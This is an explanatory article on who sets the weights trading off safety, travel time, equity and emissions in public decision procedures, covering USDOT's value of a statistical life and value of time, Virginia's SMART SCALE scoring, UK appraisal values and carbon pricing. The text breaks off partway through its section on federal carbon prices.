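# Who sets the tradeoff weights between safety, travel time, equity and emissions in public algorithms

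## What a tradeoff weight is and where public agencies use one

A tradeoff weight is a number that sets how much of one goal a procedure gives up to gain a unit of another. Public agencies need these weights when a decision affects several goals and they want a standing rule for making it. The clearest cases are in transport. A road scheme can prevent deaths, save drivers time, raise or cut emissions, and help one neighbourhood more than the next. A traffic signal divides waiting time among people travelling on foot, by bicycle, by bus and by car. Some of the weights are published in tables under an official's signature. Others are software settings, and some are side effects of rules that nobody thought of as setting a weight.

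### From several goals to one choice

Suppose a department has ten road projects and money for one. Its analysts predict what each project would do, in whatever unit suits the effect: deaths avoided, hours saved, tonnes of carbon dioxide. The predictions settle the matter by themselves only if one project beats the other nine on every count, which is rare. Otherwise the department needs a way to turn several numbers into one, and a common way is the weighted sum:

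V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is one effect of the project, each w is the weight on that effect, and V is the project's score. Harmful effects enter with a minus sign. The analysts calculate V for all ten projects and choose the one with the highest score. This makes the formula an objective function, which is a formula whose value a procedure tries to make as large or as small as possible.

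If a project does one unit worse on the first goal, its score falls by w₁. To make up the loss, it must do w₁/w₂ units better on the second. That ratio is the exchange rate between the two goals. It is easier to judge than the weights because it comes in natural units, such as hours of delay per death avoided. Doubling every weight leaves the exchange rates unchanged, so the ranking of projects stays the same.

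The size of the weights starts to matter once money is one of the terms. A dollar of construction cost has a weight of one, so every other weight becomes a price in dollars, and the sum shows whether a project is worth building as well as whether it is better than the alternatives. This method is called cost-benefit analysis, or "benefit-cost analysis" in American agencies. It adds up a project's effects in money, using a standard price for each kind of effect. A weighted sum can miss some reasonable compromises altogether, which matters most in controllers that learn.

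### One rail crossing

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) teaches the method with an invented rail crossing. The example comes from *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the Nationally Significant Multimodal Freight and Highway Projects*, June 2026 training slides by USDOT economist Jordan Riesenberg for applicants to the federal INFRA grant program. Trains at the crossing delay 1,000 cars a day by an average of two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. The applicant proposes a $50 million project to improve two miles of track and take the road over or under the railway. Riesenberg assumes, for simplicity, that this would end both the delays and the deaths.

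Seven deaths in ten years is 0.7 a year. The department values each death avoided at $13.7 million, so safety is worth 0.7 × $13.7 million = $9.59 million a year. The $13.7 million figure, in 2024 dollars, is a value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value put on reducing many small risks that add up to one expected death. For analyses in 2025 dollars, USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million.

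The slides calculate the time saved by multiplying two minutes (2/60 of an hour) by 1,000 cars, 1.52 people per car and 365 days, which gives 18,493 person-hours a year. The department values each person-hour saved at $21.80, so the year's savings are worth $403,155.

Dividing $13.7 million by $21.80 gives the exchange rate implied by the two prices, about 628,000 person-hours per death avoided, or nearly 72 years of one person's time, day and night. At that rate, each of the thousand cars would have to wait about 48 minutes every day for the delay at this crossing to count as much as the deaths.

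Riesenberg then runs the benefits over ten years of operation and discounts them at 7% a year, so that a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. Discounted benefits of $57.3 million stand against discounted costs of $40.8 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4. Halving one price at a time shows how much of that result rests on each:

| Prices used | Safety, per year | Time, per year | Total, per year | Person-hours per death | Benefit-cost ratio |
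|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as published | $9.59m | $0.40m | $9.99m | 628,000 | 1.40 |
| Price per death halved | $4.80m | $0.40m | $5.20m | 314,000 | 0.73 |
| Price per hour halved | $9.59m | $0.20m | $9.79m | 1,257,000 | 1.38 |

Halving the dollar value of an hour barely changes the total. Halving the value of a death pushes the project's benefits below its costs, and under INFRA's rules the department cannot select a large project unless it finds that the benefits are reasonably likely to exceed the costs. The crossing breaks even at about $9.6 million per death. A cut of roughly that size is a reasonable test, since in USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), when the standard value was $9.1 million, the department told analysts to try $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well.

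These proportions come from a crossing with a terrible safety record. On a crowded motorway with few deaths, the price of an hour would largely determine the result. The crossing is also an easy case because deaths and delays fall together. Often, reducing one increases the other. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules "sometimes include provisions that slow travel". A lower speed limit that prevents one death a year and adds 500,000 hours to drivers' travel time would pass at 628,000 hours per death, but fail if the price of a death were halved.

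### Four forms of weight

A price in dollars is the most visible form a weight can take, and it is fairly easy to trace who sets it. According to USDOT's *Office of the Chief Economist* page, that office drafts the guidance on both of the prices used at the crossing. The Assistant Secretary for Transportation Policy, a political appointee, issues the value of time. The department's General Counsel must also sign the value of a statistical life. Putnam and Coes (2021) signed that year's update, *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, as the acting holders of those two offices.

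Federal agencies use these two prices widely. USDOT's *What Is a Benefit-Cost Analysis (BCA)?* lists at least nine federal grant programs that require a benefit-cost analysis for at least some projects. The department uses the same two values when it writes regulations, according to USDOT's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. The agency that regulates trucks includes the price of a death in the crash costs behind its own rules, according to FMCSA's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). A couple of officials can therefore affect a great many decisions by changing one of the two values.

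Other agencies use percentages in a scoring formula instead of dollar values. Virginia ranks candidate transport projects with a system called SMART SCALE, which puts each project's effects on a scale from 0 to 100 (normalisation) and then weights them. In Northern Virginia, congestion relief has a weight of 45% and safety 15%. In most rural areas, safety has a weight of 40% and congestion relief 10%. A point of safety is therefore worth a third of a point of congestion relief in Northern Virginia and four points in those rural areas, a twelvefold difference within one state. The number of crashes or hours that a point represents depends on which other projects are competing that year.

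Three groups helped set those percentages. The state legislature named the factors in the Code of Virginia's *Statewide prioritization process for project selection* and left it to the Commonwealth Transportation Board, most of whose members the governor appoints, to "weight the factors". But the original act, in LegiScan's *VA HB2* (2014), requires the board to weight congestion highest in two districts, Northern Virginia and Hampton Roads. Staff at the state's transport agencies developed the measures within each factor, and these measures have their own weights. For example, access to jobs for disadvantaged people makes up 20% of the accessibility factor. Accessibility counts for 25% of the total in Northern Virginia and 10% in most rural areas, so the jobs measure counts for 5% of the total in Northern Virginia and 2% in those rural areas.

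A third kind of weight is harder to recognize because it takes the form of a limit or a priority order. Gemeente Eindhoven's *Nota verkeerslichten 2024* (2024) sets maximum waits at the Dutch city's traffic lights, such as 80 seconds for a cyclist and 110 seconds for a driver at a junction inside the ring road. The city also sets lower targets, such as an average of 10 seconds for buses on its high-quality lines and 20 seconds for cars going straight ahead on the ring. When a junction cannot meet all its targets, the city uses a ranking of road users to decide whose targets take priority, and the ranking differs between the areas inside, on and outside the ring. Ambulances and fire engines may make other road users wait longer than the maximum, but buses may not.

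A ceiling still trades one thing for another, but abruptly. Under an 80-second ceiling, a cyclist's wait can grow from 40 seconds to 79 without penalty, but no saving in drivers' time, however large, can justify an 81st second. Economists can calculate the tradeoff weight that such a limit implies, though nobody wrote it down. Who set the targets is also harder to trace than in Virginia. A consulting firm, DTV Consultants, wrote the document for the municipality, taking many of the targets from policies the city's leaders had already adopted and drawing up others where policy had none.

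The fourth form is a coefficient in a controller's objective, inside software that few people outside the trade ever see. TRANSYT, a widely known program for timing traffic signals, searches for the timings that give the lowest "Performance Index", which TRL Software's *TRANSYT Main Features* page defines as an economic cost based on stops and delays. The vendor therefore decides what goes into the index, but the engineer who runs the program can adjust it. According to the same page, green waves on key routes, which are runs of signals that turn green one after another, "can be easily favoured" through weightings and penalties. The engineer often has a choice of program too. FHWA, the federal highway agency, noted in an older report on signal timing that practitioners can choose from many optimisation models. In experimental controllers that learn by trial and error, the coefficients are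 part of the reward, the score the system learns to increase, and the researcher who builds the controller usually writes them.

Elected or appointed officials are less likely to have chosen the weights further down this range. Virginia's legislators, for example, argued over congestion in a bill, while a penalty on stops in a signal-timing file may be one engineer's judgement or a software default.

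### What an option will do, and how much it counts

All of these procedures involve two questions that people often confuse. The first is what an option will do, such as how many deaths the new crossing will prevent and how long cars will wait. This is a matter of measurement, so more data can settle it, at least in principle. The second is how much each effect counts, such as how many hours of delay a death is worth. This is a value judgment that traffic data can't settle.

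The two are easy to confuse because the formula multiplies them. If the crossing's true average were 0.35 deaths a year instead of 0.7, the safety benefit would drop to $4.8 million, the same as if the price of a death had halved. Someone who sees only the final ratio cannot tell whether a dispute is about facts or values. The death rate can also be uncertain, because seven deaths is a small number. A crossing with a long-run average of five or nine deaths per decade could easily have seven in any particular ten years.

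Some agencies have different people estimate a project's effects and set the weights. USDOT's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) lets applicants use local data where they have it, since a town knows its own traffic better than the department does, but asks them to apply national dollar values for deaths, injuries and travel time. Otherwise each applicant would have a reason to overvalue its own residents' time. The guidance also asks for the calculations in an unlocked spreadsheet so that reviewers can change an input and see how the result changes. In Virginia, technical staff calculate each project's effects and the board sets the factor weights. For at least a tenth of the applications, a colleague who took no part in the first analysis repeats it blind.

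A tradeoff weight involves both measurement and value judgement. Economists estimate the price of a death or an hour from evidence about people's choices, but letting those choices set the price is a value judgement, and so is using one national figure for rich and poor travellers alike. Deciding which effects to include in the sum is also a value judgement. USDOT analyses who gains and who loses separately and does not add the results to the benefits, so a gain to a poor district has the same weight in the sum as an equal gain to a rich one.

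The weight on carbon dioxide can change greatly while the measured emissions stay the same. Caltrans, California's transport department, has published a comparison of its own standard values with the federal ones for 2026. California's tool prices a ton of carbon dioxide at $48, a figure that Caltrans attributes to USDOT guidance, while the federal value is now $0. USDOT stopped recommending a price for greenhouse gases in May 2025. Riesenberg's slides cite an executive order, "Unleashing American Energy", and a memorandum from the White House budget office as the reason. Cutting emissions by a thousand tons therefore adds $48,000 to a project's benefits under California's values and nothing under the federal ones.

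## How agencies price a death avoided and an hour saved

Two prices, $13.7 million for a death avoided and $21.80 for an hour saved, determined the benefits of the rail crossing. No market sells either one directly, so USDOT infers both prices from choices people make, such as which job to take or whether to pay a toll. Its economists have to choose between reasonable alternatives at several points, and some of their decisions have moved the price of a death avoided by millions of dollars.

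### From a small risk to the price of a death

Suppose 1,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on a particular road this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $1.42 million to avoid an expected 0.1 deaths (1,000 × 1/10,000). Dividing the money by the deaths gives $14.2 million, the department's current value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is therefore based on what people would pay for a small gain in safety, not on a price that any of them put on a whole life.

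The method assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of a person who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk and $5,000 to remove a risk five times as large. The department accepts that this proportion no longer holds once the payment is a substantial part of a year's income. The value of a statistical life (VSL) therefore cannot show what someone would pay to avoid a grave risk, though most road projects and safety rules change much smaller risks.

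Analysts in the 1960s and 1970s instead valued a death by the victim's lost future earnings. By that measure, the death of a retired person costs almost nothing. Economists came to think it understated the loss for everyone else too, since people do not value their friends and relatives mainly for their pay.

Researchers now estimate willingness to pay from surveys, purchases and the labour market. In a survey they can describe the risk exactly, but the answers are hypothetical, and the amounts people offer often don't rise in proportion to the risk, although the calculation requires that they do. Purchases of safety equipment are real choices but hard to interpret. Someone who pays $60 for a bicycle helmet may value the protection at far more than $60, or may have picked that helmet for its looks.

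The department bases its value of a death avoided on wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,420 more. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job together earn an extra $14.2 million, and on average one more of them dies. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use statistical models to isolate the part of pay that goes with risk. Their data improved when a complete federal count of fatal injuries at work replaced samples. Some studies also follow the same people from job to job, which avoids comparing a cautious worker with a daring one.

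### How $2.5 million became $14.2 million

USDOT set its first departmental value for a statistical life, $2.5 million, in 1993 and had raised it for inflation to $3.0 million by 2002. In a 2008 memorandum, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, General Counsel Gribbin and the department's head of transportation policy called that figure "seriously out of date" and replaced it with $5.8 million. They based the new value on five studies, four of which pooled the results of many earlier ones.

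By 2013 the department had lost confidence in the data behind those earlier studies. It convened a panel of five economists, who unanimously advised it to use only wage studies from the previous ten years that drew on the complete count of workplace deaths. Staff found fifteen and set six aside. Two of the six gave no figure for their full sample, one covered only professional drivers, and one measured risk by occupation alone. The other two produced estimates the department considered implausibly high, $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars. Estimates from the remaining nine studies ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.14 million, which the department rounded to $9.1 million.

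Dropping the two highest results lowered the average, and so the price of a death, by some $3.6 million, from about $12.7 million. There was a case for dropping both, and an author had acknowledged that one set of estimates was very high. A median would have fallen much less, from $9.76 million to $9.05 million. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University who sat on the panel, wrote or co-wrote six of the nine studies. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but the whole department uses a price that depends heavily on one group of researchers.

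Since 2013 the department has updated the value by formula:

VSL in the new year = VSL in the base year × (P₁/P₀) × (I₁/I₀)^ε

P is the consumer price index, I is median weekly earnings after inflation, and ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose 3.23% and real earnings rose 1.79%. With ε at 1.0, the updated VSL is $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or $9.6 million.

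The department also had to use judgement in choosing the elasticity. Its 2011 guidance used 0.55, but newer studies estimated it at about 1.3 to 1.6, and theoretical work also suggested a figure above 1.0. The department chose 1.0 as a moderate value while the research remained unsettled. The choice made little difference over those three years, since 0.55 would have given $9.5 million, but the difference grows as real earnings rise.

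| Guidance issued | Change in VSL | Multiplied by | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 2002 | $2.5m to $3.0m | 1.20 | Inflation |
| 2002 to 2008 | $3.0m to $5.8m | 1.93 | New evidence |
| 2008 to 2013 | $5.8m to $9.1m | 1.57 | New choice of studies |
| 2013 to 2026 | $9.1m to $14.2m | 1.56 | Prices and real earnings |

Two changes in method account for $6.1 million of the $11.7 million rise, and indexing accounts for the other $5.6 million. Together, those changes tripled the value, while indexing multiplied it by about 1.9. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of method, because each change also adjusted for several years of inflation.

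USDOT updates its value for a death avoided each year by posting a new figure on its website. The Assistant Secretary for Transportation Policy and the General Counsel need to sign a new memorandum only if the method changes significantly. The yearly updates have raised the value from $11.6 million to $14.2 million since the last memorandum, in March 2021.

The department values each injury as a fraction of a death: 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. Changing the value of a death therefore changes the value of every injury by the same percentage. At the 2015 value of a death, preventing a serious injury was worth about $1.0 million.

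The department tells analysts that its values "do not establish a threshold dividing justifiable from unjustifiable actions". In 2016 it asked them to repeat their calculations using values of $5.4 million and $13.4 million, and warned that it could not reliably estimate the probability that the true value fell outside that range. A grant program can still set such a threshold, as INFRA does for large projects.

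### The price of an hour

Agencies value an hour saved more simply, as a percentage of hourly income. The percentages come from research on what travellers give up to save time. A driver who pays a $4 toll to save 12 minutes values time at at least $20 an hour. Researchers study such choices between toll roads and free ones, or between cars and trains, and also ask people to choose between hypothetical trips.

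The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance for the Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (1997) replaced a set of separate methods for each form of transport. USDOT kept its percentages in the 2016 update, which gives the calculation in full. For travel by road and conventional rail, it comes to this:

| Kind of travel time | Share of hourly income | Plausible range | Value in 2015 |
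|---|---|---|---|
| Local personal trips, including commuting | 50% | 35–60% | $13.60 |
| Personal trips between cities | 70% | 60–90% | $19.00 |
| Walking, waiting, standing or cycling on personal trips | 100% | 80–120% | $27.20 |
| Business travel during working hours | 100% | 80–120% | $25.40 |

For personal trips, the department divided median household income, $56,516, by the 2,080 hours in a full-time working year. That gave $27.20 an hour, half of which is $13.60. For business trips, it multiplied the median wage of $17.40 by 1.46 to include benefits and payroll taxes, reasoning that an employer loses the full cost of an employee's time. Because the first calculation uses household income and the second uses an individual's pay, an hour spent waiting for a bus on a personal errand is valued slightly higher than an hour of a business traveller's time.

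Agencies value personal time less than working time because most people cannot turn a shorter commute into extra paid hours, they pay tax on what they earn, and one person's wages often support a family. Agencies value savings in waiting and walking time more than savings in time spent in a vehicle because people dislike waiting and walking more. A planner who shortens the wait for a bus by five minutes can therefore claim twice the benefit of one who shortens the ride by five minutes.

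The percentages are a compromise between studies with differing results. The values recommended for car commuters in seven European countries, which the department converted into 2008 dollars, ranged from $6.77 an hour in Sweden to $18.52 in Spain. The department acknowledged that its own figure for personal travel was among the higher ones it had examined, and that the research was not uniform enough "to eliminate arbitrariness".

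USDOT then converts vehicle-hours into person-hours by multiplying them by the average number of occupants. Everyone's time counts, whether or not they have their own reason to arrive sooner, so a parent driving three children counts as four travellers. A full bus therefore gets much more weight than a car. At $21.80 per person-hour, an hour's delay costs $872 for a bus with 40 passengers and about $33 for a car with the average 1.52 occupants.

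Caltrans lists the current federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities, with waiting time valued at twice the ordinary rate. Caltrans's own standard value for a person in a car is lower, at $16.45 in 2021 dollars, or half the average wage in California. Federal analysts tie the price of a death to weekly earnings and the price of a personal hour to household income, so the ratio between them can change. The values in 2015 dollars made one death avoided equal to about 706,000 hours saved in local personal travel. The 2024 values make it equal to 628,000 hours, so an hour is now worth more relative to a death, although no official announced a new ratio.

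### The same two prices in the UK

A minister's answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, put Britain's "value of preventing a fatality" at £1.14 million in 2000 prices for both road and rail. That was roughly $1.7 million at the exchange rates of the time, when USDOT was using $3.0 million.

The UK government keeps its appraisal values in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book*, part of its Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG). The department updates the economic data behind these values as official statistics and forecasts change, but these updates do not correct old estimates. A government scoping study concluded that the values for life and health needed new research, and the department's *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026) commits it to work with other departments on a new study that will re-estimate the value of preventing a fatality and the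 value of a year of life.

The UK values all travel time outside work, including commuting, at one national average, whatever the form of transport. Business travel has separate values by mode, and these rise with distance because people on longer business trips tend to earn more. The UK once priced business time from wages, much as USDOT does, but now uses a survey from 2014 and 2015 of what people would pay to save it. The change matters most for trains, where passengers can work. In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), a panel of academics noted that rail business travellers still put a cost on travel time even if they do some work on board.

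The process is also more public than the American one. After the survey, the department held a three-month consultation on its proposed values from October 2015. Its response, *Understanding and valuing the impacts of transport investment*, covers the new figures and the arguments over small time savings and local values. The department now plans another national study, partly because travel patterns have changed since the pandemic and people can do more on their phones and laptops while travelling.

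Other countries value travel time differently. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road authorities, has suggested valuing personal time at 40% of average earnings. New Zealand's own guidelines have followed Sweden's and Norway's in letting the value vary between groups of travellers according to what each group would pay.

### One price for everyone

Willingness to pay for safety rises with income. If the department applied its income elasticity of 1.0 to individuals, it would value a death avoided at $7.1 million for someone with half the median income and $28.4 million for someone with twice the median. Economists have also estimated separate values for men and women, Black and white workers, immigrants, and smokers.

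The US Department of Transportation uses none of these differences. Its 2016 guidance prescribes a single national value regardless of age, income or form of transport. The department says its rules usually affect a broad cross-section of the public, and it also cites unexplained "other policy reasons". It raises the value over time because richer people pay more for safety, but it does not vary the value between people on the same grounds. Using one average is workable when a rule affects such a broad group, but refusing to price a poor passenger's life below a rich one's is also a value judgement.

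The sharpest American dispute was over age. In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency published an alternative estimate of the benefits of the Clear Skies Initiative, a proposed air-pollution law, that valued preventing the death of someone aged 70 or over at 37% less than preventing that of a younger adult. Critics called this the "senior death discount". After protests from organisations for older people, the agency abandoned it in 2003, and the White House budget office told agencies not to adjust the VSL for age.

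The argument for adjusting the value of preventing a death by age is that older people have fewer years to lose. If each year of life has the same value, preventing the death of someone with 12 years left is worth less than a third as much as preventing the death of someone with 40. But the VSL measures what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, which may not fall in proportion to the years they have left. Older people may have more savings and fewer other things to spend them on. Wage studies can compare older and younger workers, but they help little here because they have no data on retired people. An agency might also decide to protect everyone equally even if older people would pay less. USDOT currently tells analysts to make no adjustment for infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, but to inform decision-makers when a measure particularly affects these groups.

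The department values time less uniformly than it values deaths avoided. For ordinary surface travel, it tells analysts to use national incomes and not substitute local ones. For air and high-speed rail, it multiplied the 2015 personal value by 1.9 and the business value by 2.5, because air passengers had higher incomes. An hour of business travel was therefore worth $63.20 in the air and $25.40 on the road. The department justifies the higher values by saying that planes and fast trains are not close substitutes for slower travel, but it does not allow the same kind of income difference when valuing deaths avoided.

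### Should an hour be worth the same on every trip?

Börjesson and Eliasson (2018), in *Should values of time be differentiated?*, argue that a single value of time is a mistake. They start from the fact that a person's value of time is a ratio:

value of time = μ/λ

Here μ is how much an extra hour adds to the traveller's wellbeing and λ is how much an extra dollar adds. The value of an hour saved can be high because the trip is miserable or the traveller has little time to spare, which raises μ, or because the traveller is rich and an extra dollar makes little difference to them, which lowers λ.

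The case for a uniform "equity value" of time rests on λ, which measures how much an extra dollar matters to a person. Suppose two commuters would gain equally from saving an hour, but a dollar matters half as much to the richer one. The richer commuter will pay twice as much to save the hour, so a cost-benefit analysis that uses each person's own value will count that hour double. Börjesson and Eliasson show that this is mathematically the same as weighting each person's wellbeing by 1/λ, which favours the rich. A single value for everyone follows if taxpayers fund the project, fares stay the same and everyone gains equally from an hour saved.

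They accept that reasoning but question when it holds, starting with fares. Suppose a city can spend $3 per trip on either making a bus ten minutes faster or cutting the fare. At the American rate of $21.80 an hour, the ten minutes are worth $3.63, so the city speeds up the bus. But if the passengers are poor and would pay only $12 an hour to save time, the faster trip is worth only $2 to them. The uniform value, which was meant to help them, has led the city to reject a fare cut that would have left them better off.

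Another condition for removing the effect of income from values of time is that travellers keep the gains. A faster line can push up nearby rents, and landlords then get much of the benefit. The rent they can charge depends on what tenants would actually pay for the shorter journey, which is another reason to use actual values. Börjesson and Eliasson lean towards using travellers' actual values in most cases, because public authorities control many fares and charges and travellers seldom keep all the benefits. Where neither is true, they would remove the effect of income but keep the differences due to comfort, purpose and mode.

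Börjesson and Eliasson then tested how much this choice matters, using Swedish survey data from 2008. Removing the effect of income changed the average values only modestly. The largest changes were an 18% rise for short non-commuting bus trips and a 10% fall for commuting by car. Most of the variation between modes, purposes and distances had other causes. This is good evidence against removing every difference in the name of fairness, at least in Sweden. Incomes there are unusually equal, as they point out, and the effect of income could be much larger in a more unequal country.

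The British panel accepts that the value of time varies enormously between people and trips, but considers it unrealistic for national guidance to capture that variation. It puts more weight on clarity and on keeping the analysis proportionate. It also rejects lower values of working time for regions with low productivity, arguing that lower local prices largely offset the lower pay, so the adjustment would generally be wrong. USDOT similarly argues that the link between income and the value of time is too uncertain for fine adjustments to make the results more realistic.

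These replies are strong objections to setting a separate value for every region or group of passengers. They are much weaker objections to a few broad distinctions, some of which both governments already make. USDOT doubles the rate for waiting time, and the UK sets separate values for business trips by mode. Börjesson and Eliasson themselves know of no government that sets values explicitly by income. The remaining dispute is whether the calculation should also include differences between modes and trips that are partly due to income.

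### Whether private choices can set a public price

Wages are good evidence for the price governments should put on safety only if workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are, researchers can isolate the pay that compensates for the danger, people would make similar choices about road safety, and governments should follow those choices.

The department concedes that workers may misjudge their risks, but adds that someone who knows a particular site may judge its risks better than a researcher using industry averages. Better data on deaths helps researchers measure the danger, but not what workers believed about it when they took the job. Researchers have become better at isolating the extra pay for danger, especially in studies that follow people who change jobs. However, the discarded estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million show that the result can still depend on how the researcher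 builds the model.

Applying the result to roads is harder to justify, because it means using a value estimated for one group on another, which economists call "benefit transfer". Wage studies leave out children and retired people, who also die in crashes, and a roofer accepts a risk for higher pay while a pedestrian gets nothing in return. In practice, the department uses an average for a broad group of workers and tests higher and lower values.

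The last premise is a moral one. People may want their government to be more careful with other people's lives than they are with their own, and a willingness-to-pay study would miss that. Some researchers have therefore asked people to choose as citizens instead of as customers. Sweden's Vision Zero policy rejects in principle any trade of deaths for travel time. Defenders of the VSL argue that a limited budget forces the trade anyway. An agency that refuses to name a price still turns down some safety projects as too expensive, and its decisions imply a price that may vary widely from one project to the next. This is a strong argument for a consistent, published number, but it does not show that the number should come from wages.

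A related objection is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A worker with few savings and few other job offers may accept danger for very little extra money, which researchers will record as a low value of safety. If the estimates include such workers' choices, the price an agency puts on a death avoided will be lower. Using the same price for everyone stops the agency from valuing poor people's lives below rich people's, but that price still reflects the incomes and bargaining power of the workers studied. An agency could correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person, though few use such income-based weights in their main calculation.

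A uniform price for a death avoided can also work against the people it protects, depending on who pays, as with travel time in the bus example. A poor driver gains from the high national price when taxpayers fund a safer junction. But if a rule makes every new car safer and more expensive, the same driver has to pay for more safety than he or she would have chosen.

### Two minutes here and there

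Many transport projects save a large number of people very little time each. At the rail crossing, the entire time benefit comes from avoiding two-minute delays. Critics argue that if nobody can do anything useful with two minutes, adding up thousands of these savings produces no real benefit. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research group, also objects that most congestion studies value time at 50% to 100% of wages, which is more than motorists will usually pay for small savings. Some of the research that USDOT reviewed also found that small savings had negligible value.

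USDOT replies that nobody has shown convincingly where the cut-off should lie, and that any large saving is made up of smaller ones. Suppose a city improves twenty junctions along a commuter route over ten years and saves 30 seconds at each. If analysts ignored savings of less than a minute, each project would have a time benefit of zero, though together they would save commuters ten minutes. The same improvements packaged as one project would count in full. The rule would also let an agency slow everyone down by 30 seconds at a time without recording any cost.

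As further evidence, the British panel notes that people dash across roads and drive impatiently to gain a few seconds, and that passenger numbers respond to quite small timetable changes. Ramjerdi and Dillen (2007), in *Gap between Willingness-to-Pay (WTP) and Willingness-to-Accept (WTA) Measures*, suggest that surveys find low values because people who have to decide quickly, and are unsure what the time is worth, may hold back from paying. If so, the surveys record a short-term value, and the long-term value should be considerably higher because people can rearrange their days around a permanent saving.

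The adding-up argument is a convincing reason to price every minute at the same rate, but it isn't evidence that the rate is right. Critics have a better case against the rate itself, because USDOT's percentage is so high by international standards. The Department for Transport plans to re-examine small time savings in its new national study.

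## How agencies price emissions, and what happens when they stop

Agencies can infer the price of a death or an hour of travel time from people's choices, because the person who pays also gets the safety or the time. This doesn't work for emissions, because carbon dioxide from a car in Ohio warms the whole planet for centuries and most of the people it harms have no say in the trip. Agencies therefore have to calculate a price, which some do by estimating the damage a tonne will do and others by taking the cost of meeting a climate target that the law already requires.

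### Damage or target

Economists call the damage-based price the social cost of carbon. To estimate it, they run a model twice. The first run projects population, economic output and emissions far into the future, then the resulting warming and harm, such as deaths in heatwaves, lost crops and flooded coasts. The second run adds a small pulse of carbon dioxide in one year. They discount the extra harm back to that year and divide it by the number of tonnes in the pulse.

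Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, recommended a price of €300 for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2024, calculated with extra weight on harm in poorer countries. In its November 2024 guidance for grant applicants, USDOT used $241 for the same year, rising to $375 in 2054, based on a 2023 report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The price rises because a tonne emitted later adds to a hotter climate and harms a larger economy. Under the USDOT guidance, avoiding a tonne was worth about as much as saving 12 hours of personal travel time, and preventing a death was worth about as much as avoiding 55,000 tonnes.

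The UK uses a target-based carbon price, which its energy department works out from Parliament's target of net zero emissions by 2050. Suppose a country must cut 100 tonnes. Insulation can remove 60 of them at £50 each and heat pumps another 30 at £150, but the last ten need an industrial process that costs £260 a tonne. The carbon price is then £260, because a road scheme that adds a tonne means the country must cut another tonne at about that cost. The department applied this method to the whole economy and in 2021 published values of £264 a tonne for 2026 and £378 for 2050, in 2020 prices, with a range of 50% either side.

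A target-based price spares analysts from estimating flood damage in the year 2200, but it requires them to forecast the cost of future technology, which is also uncertain. The price makes sense only if the government intends to meet the target. Otherwise nobody cuts emissions elsewhere to offset an extra tonne, and the true cost of that tonne is the damage it does. The United States has no binding national limit on emissions, so its federal agencies have relied on estimates of damage.

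### How the discount rate changes the price

Much of the harm from a tonne emitted today comes many decades later, so the price depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future effects. The present value of an effect in t years is:

present value = future value / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 2%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as $138 today. At 3.1% it counts as $47, and at 7% as $1.15. In its 2023 report, EPA priced a tonne emitted in 2020 at $120 using a 2.5% rate, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%, so lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled the price.

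One way to choose the rate is to build it from its parts:

r = ρ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Future people will probably be richer, which is one reason to give less weight to a dollar of damage to them. The remaining term, ρ, reduces the weight of harm purely because it comes later. Economists can forecast growth, but choosing ρ requires a moral judgment about whether people born later should count for less. At a ρ of 1%, harm in 70 years counts half as much as the same harm today, even if the victims are no richer. The Umweltbundesamt uses that rate for its figure of €300 per tonne. With ρ at zero, its figure is €880.

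Another approach takes the discount rate from financial markets. The US government's 7% rate reflects what private investment earns before tax, on the reasoning that public spending displaces that investment. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rate for the whole government in documents called circulars. USDOT's 2024 guidance followed a circular that set 3.1% for most effects. The guidance used 2% for carbon dioxide because the damage can last for generations and because EPA's method had already allowed for risks to future growth.

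The discount rate also changes the value of ordinary benefits, though much less. If a road saves $1 million of travel time a year for 20 years, those savings are worth $14.7 million today at 3.1% and $10.6 million at 7%.

### From $241 to no price

Federal agencies have used the social cost of carbon since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Some members of Congress questioned whether the method followed federal guidance, while others thought the estimates were outdated and too low. In September 2023, President Biden directed agencies to consider the figure more widely, including in reviewing grant applications, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

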